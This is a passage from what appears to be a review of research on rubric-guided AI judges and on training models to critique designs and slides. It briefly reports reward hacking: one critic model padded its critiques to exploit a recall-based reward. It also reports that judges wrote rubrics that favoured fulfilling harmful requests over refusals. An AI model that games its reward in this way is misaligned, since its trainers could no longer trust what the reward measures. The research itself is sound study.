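ROUGE-L ranks the models in almost the reverse order of people's ratings. It puts the fine-tuned Qwen model first, but people rated that model well below Gemini and GPT-5.2. Hu and colleagues had trained it on critiques from the same collection, and it had learned to word its critiques like the references. Sentence embeddings do somewhat better because they rank Gemini first, but they give GPT-5.2 and ArtQuant the same score when people's ratings of the two differ by 1.6 points.

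Claude's ratings follow people's much more closely, except that they swap the top two models. Claude gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.0, while people found more to criticize. This is only modest evidence that a strong judge can tell good critics from poor ones, because there were just five models and two were clearly better than the rest. It doesn't establish that Claude could rank critics of similar quality or spot an error in a particular critique.

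Hu and colleagues tested correctness more directly with questions that have a definite answer. Four researchers wrote cases that ask whether an image suits a given purpose. One asks whether a dress would work as festive evening wear, when it is a mourning dress. For 100 cases, people also checked whether the model's explanation identified the deciding detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83 correctly and gave the right reason in 79. ArtiMuse, a model built to judge aesthetics, answered 21 correctly but gave the right reason in three.

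## Experiments that change the rubric and keep the judge

Models scored higher when given SlideAudit's definitions, but the same prompts also contained hints about how the annotators had labelled the slides. To measure what criteria contribute on their own, researchers have to change only the rubric and keep the judge and the works the same. The studies that do this mostly use written answers, and their judges either choose the better of two answers or give a score. These studies test whether a model knows what to look for, which a critic also needs, but not whether it can describe a flaw.

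### Rubrics by people and by the judge itself

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. The pairs cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. For each instruction, two annotators, drawn from a group of practitioners and PhD candidates, independently wrote yes/no criteria. They hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists into a rubric, usually of four to six items.

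Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often it picked the answer people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written | Human minus self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
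| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Every judge did better with a rubric it wrote itself, though most gained only a few points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, and the stronger judges gained almost as much as the weaker ones. Newer models now outperform all of these judges, so the gap between self-written and human-written rubrics may be smaller today.

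To check whether the rubrics or the judges were at fault, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric.

| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People who had to follow Gemini's rubrics also chose badly, which is good evidence that the rubrics were the main problem. The researchers did not have people judge these pairs without a rubric, so we don't know whether the human-written rubrics helped people or merely did no harm.

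Even with a human-written rubric, most judges got about one pair in six wrong. One rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. A judge marked one answer as failing this criterion but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

### A criterion the instruction doesn't mention

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to requirements that an instruction implies but doesn't state. In their example, a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and an accessible route even if the user mentions neither.

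Suppose one answer to this request is long and well formatted, with ten sights and a timetable, but the route includes 200 steps and no breaks. The other answer is short and plain, with five sights on level ground and a bench or café every 15 minutes. The two might score as follows on a rubric that covers only the obvious features of a tour, and on one written by someone who has thought about the walkers.

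| Criterion | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious features** | | |
| Names specific sights | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a timetable | Yes | No |
| Explains the history of each sight | Yes | No |
| Has a clear structure | Yes | Yes |
| *Score* | *4 of 4* | *2 of 4* |
| **The walkers' needs** | | |
| Names specific sights | Yes | Yes |
| Includes regular places to rest | No | Yes |
| Avoids stairs and steep hills | No | Yes |
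| Keeps the distance short | No | Yes |
| *Score* | *1 of 4* | *4 of 4* |

Using the first rubric, the judge can answer all eight questions correctly and still pick the wrong tour. Likewise, a critic will only report the missing breaks if it thinks to look for them, because nothing in the long answer is false or badly written. This may be related to Litvak's finding that the planted errors missed by every system were all omissions.

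Some real cases in *RubricBench* involve requests that nobody can fulfil as stated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to say that this is unrealistic, while the model-written rubric required specific software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

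Similarly, when a request is harmful, a model may write criteria for fulfilling it, and the judge then marks down the answer that refuses. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct answer in only 25–29% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, depending on the method, and in 89–91% with human-written ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated and human-written rubrics item by item. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Of the generated criteria, 54–76% matched no human one, and the researchers call these hallucinated. But one method wrote an average of 15.4 criteria per instruction, while the human rubrics mostly had four to six. Even if it had recovered all six human criteria with one item each, the other 9.4 (61%) would have counted as hallucinated. A model asked to rate how necessary each criterion was gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of generated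 criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Generated rubrics therefore seem to contain more irrelevant items than human ones, but the share is probably far below 54–76%.

### More computation

Zhang and colleagues had each judge generate more rubrics per instruction, which should eventually recover any criteria the models had left out by accident. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics over several rounds changed the results by about a point at most.

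Adding human-written criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. Two human criteria raised the score more than any number of generated rubrics tested. The models evidently kept generating similar criteria, and further attempts didn't produce the missing ones.

### Pairs chosen to mislead

The gap of about 27 points applies to pairs that the researchers selected for being hard to judge. They kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions: the instruction combined several requirements, judge models made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the answers, or the worse answer looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long or had neater formatting. This selection explains how DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini could do worse than guessing when they had no rubric.

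The selection probably widens the gap. The researchers chose pairs on which judges reason badly without a human rubric, which lowers the scores for the conditions without one. They did not look for pairs on which judges fail with a human rubric. They also checked some of the human rubrics against other models' answers to make sure the criteria separated good answers from bad ones, while models writing their own rubrics had no chance to do this.

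Results on more ordinary pairs are quite different. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks of answer pairs. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it had written itself, presumably because they replaced a good overall impression with a worse checklist. They did not test human-written rubrics on these pairs, but those could have improved on the score without a rubric by at most 13 points.

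### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general. Criteria such as clarity and completeness rarely separate two decent answers. Their method instead learns criteria from pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one.

A model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and proposes criteria that only the preferred one meets. The system collects these criteria from many pairs, removes near-duplicates, and trains a small network to select and weight them based on the instruction's wording. It then finds the pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right, has a model write additional plausible but inferior answers to those instructions, and derives new criteria from them. The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers in which the examples closest to the boundary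 between two classes determine its position. After three rounds, the collection has 1,024 criteria, and the system uses six of them for each new instruction.

To compare answers A and B, the judge decides for each criterion whether each answer passes and which is better. Passing when the other answer fails counts for 1 point, and being better counts for 0.25. The system multiplies these points by the criterion's weight and adds them up:

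score = sum of (weight × points for A over B)

Suppose the task is to write a short, polite email. Answer A keeps to what the user wanted to say, and answer B adds unrelated topics. The criterion for keeping to the requested content has a weight of 0.6. A passes it, B fails it and A is better, so A leads by 1.25 points. The politeness criterion has a weight of 0.3. Both answers pass it, but B is slightly more polite, so A is 0.25 points behind. The weighted total is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.675, so A wins because the total is above zero.

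With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this system scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*, compared with 83.1% for the human-written rubrics and 59.0% for self-written ones. A newer model, GPT-5.4, reached only 60.3% with its own rubrics. The learned criteria also worked for four other judges without retraining, with scores between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The system needs no human-written rubrics, but it learned from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of people's preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues had also taken some of their test pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the test data, so the system can't simply have memorized the answers, but it could still have learned the tastes of the annotators whose choices count as correct. On the three general benchmarks, it scored 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric.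 Those benchmarks left less room for improvement, but the result gives little support to the idea that the criteria would help everywhere.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the criteria. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six selected criteria had equal weight, but was 81.5% with only the highest-ranked criterion. The system seems to have learned mainly which criterion should decide between two answers, and that criterion is often quite general. About a quarter of the test pairs are coding tasks, and the system judged 83.4% of the coding pairs correctly, even though code-specific criteria made up only 32 of the 45,693 selections.

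The learned criteria and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, for example, the learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text. On the safety pairs, human rubrics remained well ahead, at 92.5% to 83.8%. Criteria learned from preferences between answers can therefore replace expert criteria in much of this test, but less so when the important requirement rarely comes up in the training data.

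### Which edits to a rubric help

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to present an existing rubric to a model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old, scored student essays and judged how well answers followed instructions. The researchers measured the models' agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings match and was also used in the test with shuffled slides.

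The results for following instructions were:

| Form of the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes/no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Yes/no questions, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes/no questions, one call each, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking the model each question in a separate call had the largest effect. When the models answered all the questions at once, they said yes far too often. PresentBench, which tests presentations with yes/no checklists, also used separate calls. For essays, separate calls usually helped, but the differences were small, and sometimes separate calls did worse.

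Examples had mixed effects. On the essay criteria, GPT-4o agreed more with people when it had three scored essays, extra context and separate calls. Its agreement on word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.452 with separate calls alone to 0.554 with all three. Llama's agreement on the same criterion fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Huynh and colleagues added the examples and context together, so we can't tell which mattered. For the yes/no questions about following instructions, examples made little difference, perhaps because they came from other tasks with other questions. SlideAudit reported a similar result when GPT-4o was given critiques of app screens as examples for critiquing slides.

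Splitting a rubric into separate criteria does not always improve agreement with human scores. GPT-4o did slightly better with separate criteria when the overall rubric was long and complicated, but mostly worse when the overall rubric was simple. These comparisons cover only three sets of essays. Different people gave the overall scores and the scores for separate criteria, so part of the difference may come from the human ratings. Combining the criteria into one score is also difficult, because counting the share of "yes" answers gives a minor requirement the same weight as an essential one.

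None of these edits adds a criterion that the rubric is missing. *RubricRAG* (2026) tries to add missing criteria by having the model retrieve expert rubrics for related questions before it writes a new one.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with experts

If several judges disagree when using the same rubric, its wording may be unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether fixing the disputed wording makes judges more accurate. A panel of five models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) made 129,770 judgements in all.

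The researchers split each rubric into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, given the disputed cases and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

The experiments covered news summaries, medical conversations and chat about everyday topics. The clearest result came from the news summaries in SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated each summary. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges and has the same scale as kappa.

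| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, but rewriting other clauses did not. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), though a small gain or loss is possible. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by a clear margin.

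Judges can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Suppose a rubric says that a summary should contain only relevant information, and a summary includes a true but minor detail. Three judges count the detail as a fault and two don't. The experts who rated the summaries didn't mind such details.

| Rubric | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges that agree with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
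| Clarified: minor details are a fault | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Clarified: minor details are acceptable | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

The judges agree perfectly under either clarification. Their earlier disagreement shows that the clause is ambiguous, but only the experts can say which reading they meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a few human labels or the original instructions.

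The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may interpret a rewritten clause in similar ways. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, but only in their own records. Most of the judges ran with little or no reasoning, so the results may not hold for the same models with more reasoning.

In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written rubrics for professional questions, judges agreed with experts about whether an answer met a criterion about as well as experts agreed with one another (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59, respectively). Because the experts agreed only this much, it would be hard to show from their labels that any judge was better. Models may therefore already be about as good as experts at applying some expert criteria, which would make choosing the criteria the weaker step. In *RubricBench*, however, human raters beat Gemini by nine points when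 both used the same human-written rubrics.

### Defects in rubrics

Expert-written rubrics can also be flawed. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of rubric flaws. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five sources, some written by people and some by models. They first wrote free-form critiques of one batch, and GPT-5.2 proposed an initial list of categories from those critiques. The experts then labelled the rubrics with these categories, noted problems that didn't fit, and revised the list together. They repeated this for four batches, until they agreed the list needed no more changes.

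The resulting list has eight kinds of defect. The examples below come from an imagined rubric for a slide about quarterly sales, and the percentages show how often the experts found each defect in real rubrics.

| Defect | Example | In human-written rubrics | In generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The slide looks professional" | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | "The title states the finding and the chart gives its units" | 26% | 60% |
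| Ungrounded | "The sales figures are correct", without the correct figures | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | "The slide uses a bar chart", when a line chart would do | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about whether the chart is legible | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | "The chart gives its units" and "The axis shows the unit" | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | "The slide has a title", which nearly every slide would pass | 21% | 40% |
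| Hackable | "The slide mentions at least five figures" | 0% | 13% |

Generated rubrics more often were vague or bundled several requirements into one item, while human-written ones more often were too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, and the rubrics came from different tasks, so the smaller differences mean little.

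In a final check, the experts' labels had an average kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.26 for flaws on slides. Unlike the slide annotators, the experts had spent four rounds discussing the definitions with one another. The published agreement rates also appear to come from about ten rubrics, so the estimate is rough.

Qi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 as a critic of rubrics by having it look for the defects. Its best F1 was 0.86, for subjective wording, but flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.85 because the experts had found this defect in nearly three quarters of them. For rigid or misaligned criteria, its F1 of 0.75 was well above what flagging every rubric would achieve. It never correctly identified a hackable rubric.

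### Physicians' rubrics

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for these defects in three medical benchmarks. For one of them, HealthBench Professional, physicians wrote 1,135 criteria for scoring answers in 525 conversations. GPT-5.4 judged 65.4% of the criteria misaligned or rigid and 29.6% non-atomic.

These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking. Across five models, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with a low-signal rubric from 12.4% to 89.7%. The models barely agreed on which rubrics had a given defect, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30, but they agreed closely when applying rubrics to decide whether an answer met a criterion, at 0.74 to 0.88.

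No physician checked the reported defects, and some may be strengths. The definition of "misaligned or rigid" covers narrow requirements that the user didn't ask for. A model could easily put a criterion about places for elderly walkers to rest in this category if it fails to recognize why they need them. Physicians presumably write many criteria that a patient wouldn't think to request.

The evidence is better for non-atomic criteria, which bundle several requirements into one, because Dixit and Hosseini measured their effect on scores. They split each bundled criterion into its parts and divided its points equally among them, so a 6-point criterion with three parts became three criteria worth 2 points each. They then had the same model grade the same answers again.

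| Original criterion | Parts the answer meets | Points before the split | Points after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of the following" | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| "All of the following" | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty for "at least one of the following" | 1 | −6 | −2 |

The scores changed as this predicts. In conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on which models answered and graded. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised it by 19 points. If the grader had just become stricter the second time, both averages would have fallen.

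Over the whole benchmark, the effects largely cancelled out. Six models answered the same questions, and two grader models each scored all the answers. With either grader, splitting every bundle lowered the six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On a mental health benchmark where more than half of the "at least one" bundles were penalties, splitting mostly raised scores slightly.

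If splitting a criterion changes the score, that doesn't mean the original criterion was wrong. When a patient could safely either see a doctor or call a nurse, an answer that recommends one of them deserves full marks, and splitting the criterion would penalize it for leaving out the other. Deciding which criteria to split requires medical knowledge.

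## What annotated critiques add as examples and training data

Annotated critiques add to a rubric by showing how a person applied a criterion to a particular piece of work. Researchers can put a few in a model's prompt as examples or train the model on thousands of them.

### The UICrit dataset

Most of the evidence on examples comes from critiques of app screens. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) hired seven designers to critique Android app screens for *UICrit*. Six of the seven had worked as designers for two years or less, though the paper calls them experienced. For each screen, a designer noted the task it supports, wrote critiques and drew a box around the area each critique was about. Each critique had to state the expected standard, how the screen falls short of it and how to fix the problem. The designers could consult Nielsen's heuristics, the CrowdCrit statements and Apple's design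 guidelines.

The paper reports 3,059 critiques of 983 screens, with one designer per screen. A later version has 11,344 critiques of 1,000 screens, with three designers per screen.

The designers also checked 5,927 comments that Gemini Pro Vision, an early vision-language model, had made about the same screens without being given any examples. They accepted 776, or 13%. Of those, 520 repeated points the designers had made themselves, covering 19% of the designers' points. Another designer might have accepted more, but 13% is very low.

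### Choosing the examples

Duan and colleagues then gave Gemini up to eight annotated screens as examples, the most that reliably fitted in its prompt. They compared random examples with examples chosen for their similarity to the screen under review. In one test, the model commented on a marked region of six screens. Three people, including two who co-wrote the paper, scored each comment 1 if valid, 0.5 if partly valid and 0 if invalid.

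| Examples in the prompt | Comments | Average rating | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0.24 | 10.8 |
| Eight random | 9 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Four that look similar | 20 | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| Eight that look similar | 11 | 0.44 | 4.8 |

Random examples raised the average rating by 0.07, and choosing similar ones added another 0.13. These figures come from very few comments, but similar examples also had an advantage when the model critiqued whole screens. The best method for whole screens used CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, to find screens that resembled the new one in both appearance and task. For example, a login screen would come with critiques of other login screens. Eight examples chosen this way gave an average rating of 0.58, compared with 0.42 for eight chosen by task alone and 0.38 for eight chosen by appearance alone.

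Six design experts, one of whom had rated comments in the earlier tests, then rated critiques of six whole screens. This time their ratings also covered the accuracy of the boxes.

| Source of the critiques | Comments | Average rating | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without examples | 29 | 0.31 | 9.0 |
| Gemini with eight similar examples | 14 | 0.48 | 6.7 |
| Designers | 17 | 0.75 | 12.8 |

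The examples raised the average rating by 55%. Some of this gain may come from better boxes, because only the version with examples had coordinates marked along the edge of the screenshot.

In both tests, the total number of comments fell. With examples, Gemini made far fewer bad comments but also seems to have made fewer good ones, so the examples improved its precision and may have reduced its recall. This is probably a good trade for most users. The experts preferred the shorter set of comments 67% of the time, but they preferred the designers' critiques to that set 81% of the time.

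### Refining critiques and boxes in rounds

Duan, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation*, used the same dataset in a longer procedure of six steps, each with its own prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o and its own examples from UICrit.

1. The model reads the design guidelines and critiques of similar screens, then writes a list of comments on the new screen.
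2. The model removes invalid comments from the list. The examples for this step are lists of good comments into which the researchers had mixed comments that UICrit's designers had rejected.
3. The model draws a box for each remaining comment, using coordinates marked along the edges of the screenshot. The examples are similar comments with the boxes that designers drew for them.
4. The model sees its box on an enlarged part of the screenshot and either accepts it or gives new coordinates, until it accepts a box or reaches a limit. To create examples, the researchers displaced a correct box by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the sequence ends in the right place.
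5. The model checks the comment and the box together. It keeps the pair if both are right and discards it if both are wrong. If only the box is wrong, the pair returns to step 4.
6. If only the comment is wrong, the model rewrites it to fit what is inside the box, and the pair returns to step 5.

The dataset contains examples of mistakes and corrections as well as finished critiques. A full run averages about seven model calls, compared with two for the earlier method.

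The researchers tested the steps that draw and refine boxes by giving the model comments that designers had written and asking where each one applied. For Gemini, the average IoU rose with each addition:

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 0.120 |
| Coordinates marked on the screenshot | 0.180 |
| Marks and examples of boxes | 0.267 |
| Marks, examples of boxes, refinement without examples | 0.279 |
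| Marks, examples of boxes, refinement with examples | 0.357 |

Refinement helped Gemini very little until the prompt included examples of refinement. Without those examples, GPT-4o changed none of its bounding boxes. Its IoU rose from 0.233 when it was given only the screenshot to 0.345 with the full method.

The comments themselves improved much less. Eighteen design experts rated Gemini's comments on 33 screens, using the same 0-to-1 scale. Comments from the earlier method, which already used similar examples, averaged 0.45, compared with 0.47 for the new procedure and 0.56 for the designers' comments. Agreement between raters was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22), so the 0.02 gain is weak evidence of improvement. When the experts ranked whole sets of comments, the new procedure ranked halfway between the earlier method and the designers. The experts preferred its comments to those of the designers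 38% of the time.

The checking steps also have drawbacks. They sometimes threw out valid comments. In one of the researchers' examples of a successful rewrite, the original comment said that the screen didn't give users enough information to understand what the app was about. The model first changed this to a complaint that two notification settings were inconsistent because only one had a dropdown menu, and then to a complaint that the layout of the settings was confusing and hard to follow. The final version is harder to dispute than the second, but it gives a designer less to act on.

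The designers' average of 0.56 is surprisingly low, given that experts rated designers' critiques at 0.75 in the earlier study. The two studies used different raters and screens, and treated boxes differently. Still, if experts reject or partly reject many of the critiques in a dataset, a model that imitates those critiques perfectly will have the same weaknesses.

### Training on the same critiques

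Duan and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 11B, directly on UICrit. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar each generated comment was to the closest comment by a designer. The trained model scored 0.84, while the six-step procedure scored 0.70 with either Gemini or GPT-4o.

But the trained model mostly repeated the dataset's most common complaints. Its comments were largely about text readability, clutter and a general lack of visual appeal, and some were wrong. The six-step procedure produced a much wider range of comments. A complaint about small text will resemble a reference critique for many screens, so a similarity score can reward a critic for repeating a few common complaints.

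### AesEval-Bench and its training data

Questions with definite answers avoid this problem. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) took professional graphic designs and used software to alter one to three elements of each, for example by moving a heading or blurring a picture. Because some alterations do no harm, annotators decided by majority vote whether each altered design had a flaw.

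The benchmark, AesEval-Bench, has twelve indicators in four groups:

- Layout: balance, layering, whitespace and alignment
- Color: harmony, contrast, appeal and psychology (the feelings that colors evoke)
- Font: legibility and hierarchy
- Graphics: image quality and relevance

A model has three tasks for each indicator. Suppose the software has changed a poster's heading to almost the same color as its background. The model must first say whether the poster has a contrast problem. It must then choose which of three boxes contains the problem, or answer "none". Finally, it must give the coordinates of a box around the problem without any options.

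The table shows averages over the twelve indicators. The last row is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained for these tasks.

| Model | Correct yes/no answers | Correct regions | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 0.171 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 70% | 0.199 |
| o3 | 71% | 66% | 0.142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 58% | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 70% | 61% | 0.223 |

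An and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o3 have no clear advantage on these tasks. But they compared different models, and they counted GPT-5 as a model without reasoning. A fairer test would run the same model with and without reasoning. Newer models have also replaced all the ones they tested.

The yes/no scores may be worse than they look. Qwen answered 21% of the yes/no questions correctly when trained only on flawed designs. If it called every design flawed, then only about 21% of the cases have a flaw, and a model that never reported one would score about 79%, more than GPT-5. This is a guess, because the same Qwen model got 53% of the regions right, which doesn't fit a model that always reports a flaw when so few cases have one.

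Removing an indicator's explanation hurt GPT-4o's performance on subjective indicators such as relevance and color psychology but made little difference for intuitive ones such as balance.

To train Qwen, the researchers needed far more labels than people could provide cheaply. They gave a strong model a few human-labelled designs as examples, told it which element the software had altered, and had it label each new design as flawed or not. Being told where to look makes this easier than finding the flaw unaided. They used another prompt to generate a short explanation linking the indicator to the relevant element's coordinates. This produced 30,000 questions with answers and explanations.

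The explanations mattered most for location. Training with them raised Qwen's IoU from 0.051 to 0.223, while training on the same answers without them raised it only to 0.078. All models also received a file with the design's layout data, so the trained model may have learned to pick out the right coordinates from that file.

The average gain of six points on the yes/no questions conceals large changes in both directions. Accuracy rose for five indicators and fell for seven, including these:

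| Indicator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 94% | 74% |
| Contrast | 91% | 67% |
| Hierarchy | 31% | 65% |
| Color psychology | 14% | 66% |

The untrained model probably gave almost the same answer for every design, which happened to be right for most legibility questions and wrong for most questions about color psychology. After training, its accuracy was more even, at about two thirds to three quarters on every indicator. But the untrained model would have been better for someone who mainly wants to catch illegible text, if its legibility scores reflected a real ability to detect it.

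### Training a slide critic

In *Presenting a Paper is an Art*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called PresAesth to critique slides. It is part of EvoPresent, their system for turning scientific papers into presentations. They made altered versions of academic slides, and two or three annotators rated each slide and marked its defects. This gave 2,000 pairs of slides, 400 of them for testing.

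PresAesth learned three tasks together: scoring a slide from 1 to 10, naming the kinds of defect it has, and choosing the better of two revisions. There are only three kinds of defect (layout and composition, typography, and images), plus a "no defect" label. Training rewarded the model for picking the right revision, for giving a score close enough to the human one, or for naming defects with an F1 above a threshold.

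| Model | Average error in score | F1 for naming defects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.64 | 0.386 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.386 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (untrained) | 1.45 | 0.375 | 54% |
| PresAesth (the same model, trained) | 1.33 | 0.389 | 88% |

Training raised the model's accuracy in comparisons by 34 percentage points but its F1 for naming defects by only 0.014. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on naming defects alone, its F1 fell to 0.305, lower than before training.

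All eight models in the test had an F1 between 0.367 and 0.389, although they differ greatly in size and ability. Noisy labels may have limited all their scores, or the models may all have flagged most slides. The slides in the comparisons were altered versions of the same originals, so PresAesth could have learned to recognize the typical alterations, which wouldn't help it choose between two slides that people had made.

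### Turning a human critique into a reward

Models often pick the correct answer based on a flawed critique, and training reinforces those critiques too if the reward depends only on which answer the model picks. Wang and colleagues had measured how common this is, so they added a reward for agreeing with a human critique.

A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the generated one, leaving out trivial remarks, and counts how many match. In terms of these counts,

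F1 = 2 × matching points / (generated points + human points)

Suppose people prefer slide A to slide B. The human critique has three points: B's chart covers its title, B's footnote is too small, and A's title states the main finding. A model also prefers A. It mentions the covered title and A's clear title, but adds that B has too many colors and lacks a logo. Two of its four points match, so

F1 = 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57

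The critique earns a bonus if F1 is above 0.5 and the model chose the better slide. If the choice is right but the critique falls short, the reward is 1. If the choice is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the critique. With a bonus of 0.5, four possible responses would earn the following:

| Response | Choice | Matching points | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique above | A | 2 of 4 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
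| The same with another trivial complaint | A | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "A looks more professional" | A | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The critique above | B | 2 of 4 | 0.57 | 0 |

During training, the model writes several responses to the same pair, and the algorithm reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If the algorithm rewarded only the choice, it would treat the first three responses as equally good.

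F1 also discourages padding, as the second response shows, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the model tended to exploit a reward based on recall alone. They withheld the bonus after wrong choices because wrong choices nearly always came with flawed critiques.

Models also grade critiques much more accurately when they have a human critique to compare with. On 49 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time unaided, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with the human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used in training, the figures were 49% and 86%.

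Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model on pairs that had them to predict the reward, then used its predictions for pairs where people had recorded only a preference. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques had worked worse than rewarding choices alone. The second model also had to keep learning during training, because when the researchers froze it, it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

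Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for one trained on choices alone. (The paper reports 64.8% for the first figure, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) This gain is modest, and the training changed the critiques more than the choices. The model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on choices alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. But more specific wording doesn't guarantee that a criticism is true, and the researchers measured critique quality with much the same matching method they had used as a reward.

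### What carries over to other kinds of work

Examples seem to help mainly with work that resembles them. As described earlier, critiques from UICrit did not help GPT-4o find labelled flaws in slides. The six-step procedure did better on more closely related designs. UICrit's screens date from around 2014, and Duan and colleagues tried the procedure on Android apps, iPhone apps and websites from 2024. They judged many of the comments helpful and the boxes reasonable, but this was their impression of a few cases, without a measured comparison. The model also called one fairly simple website too complex, probably because the examples came from phone screens, which hold less.

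The procedure can work on other tasks with different examples. The researchers used it to find and label objects in photographs, with examples from a dataset made for that purpose. GPT-4o's score on a standard detection measure rose from 11.1 to 20.2, although a model trained for the task scored 39.3.

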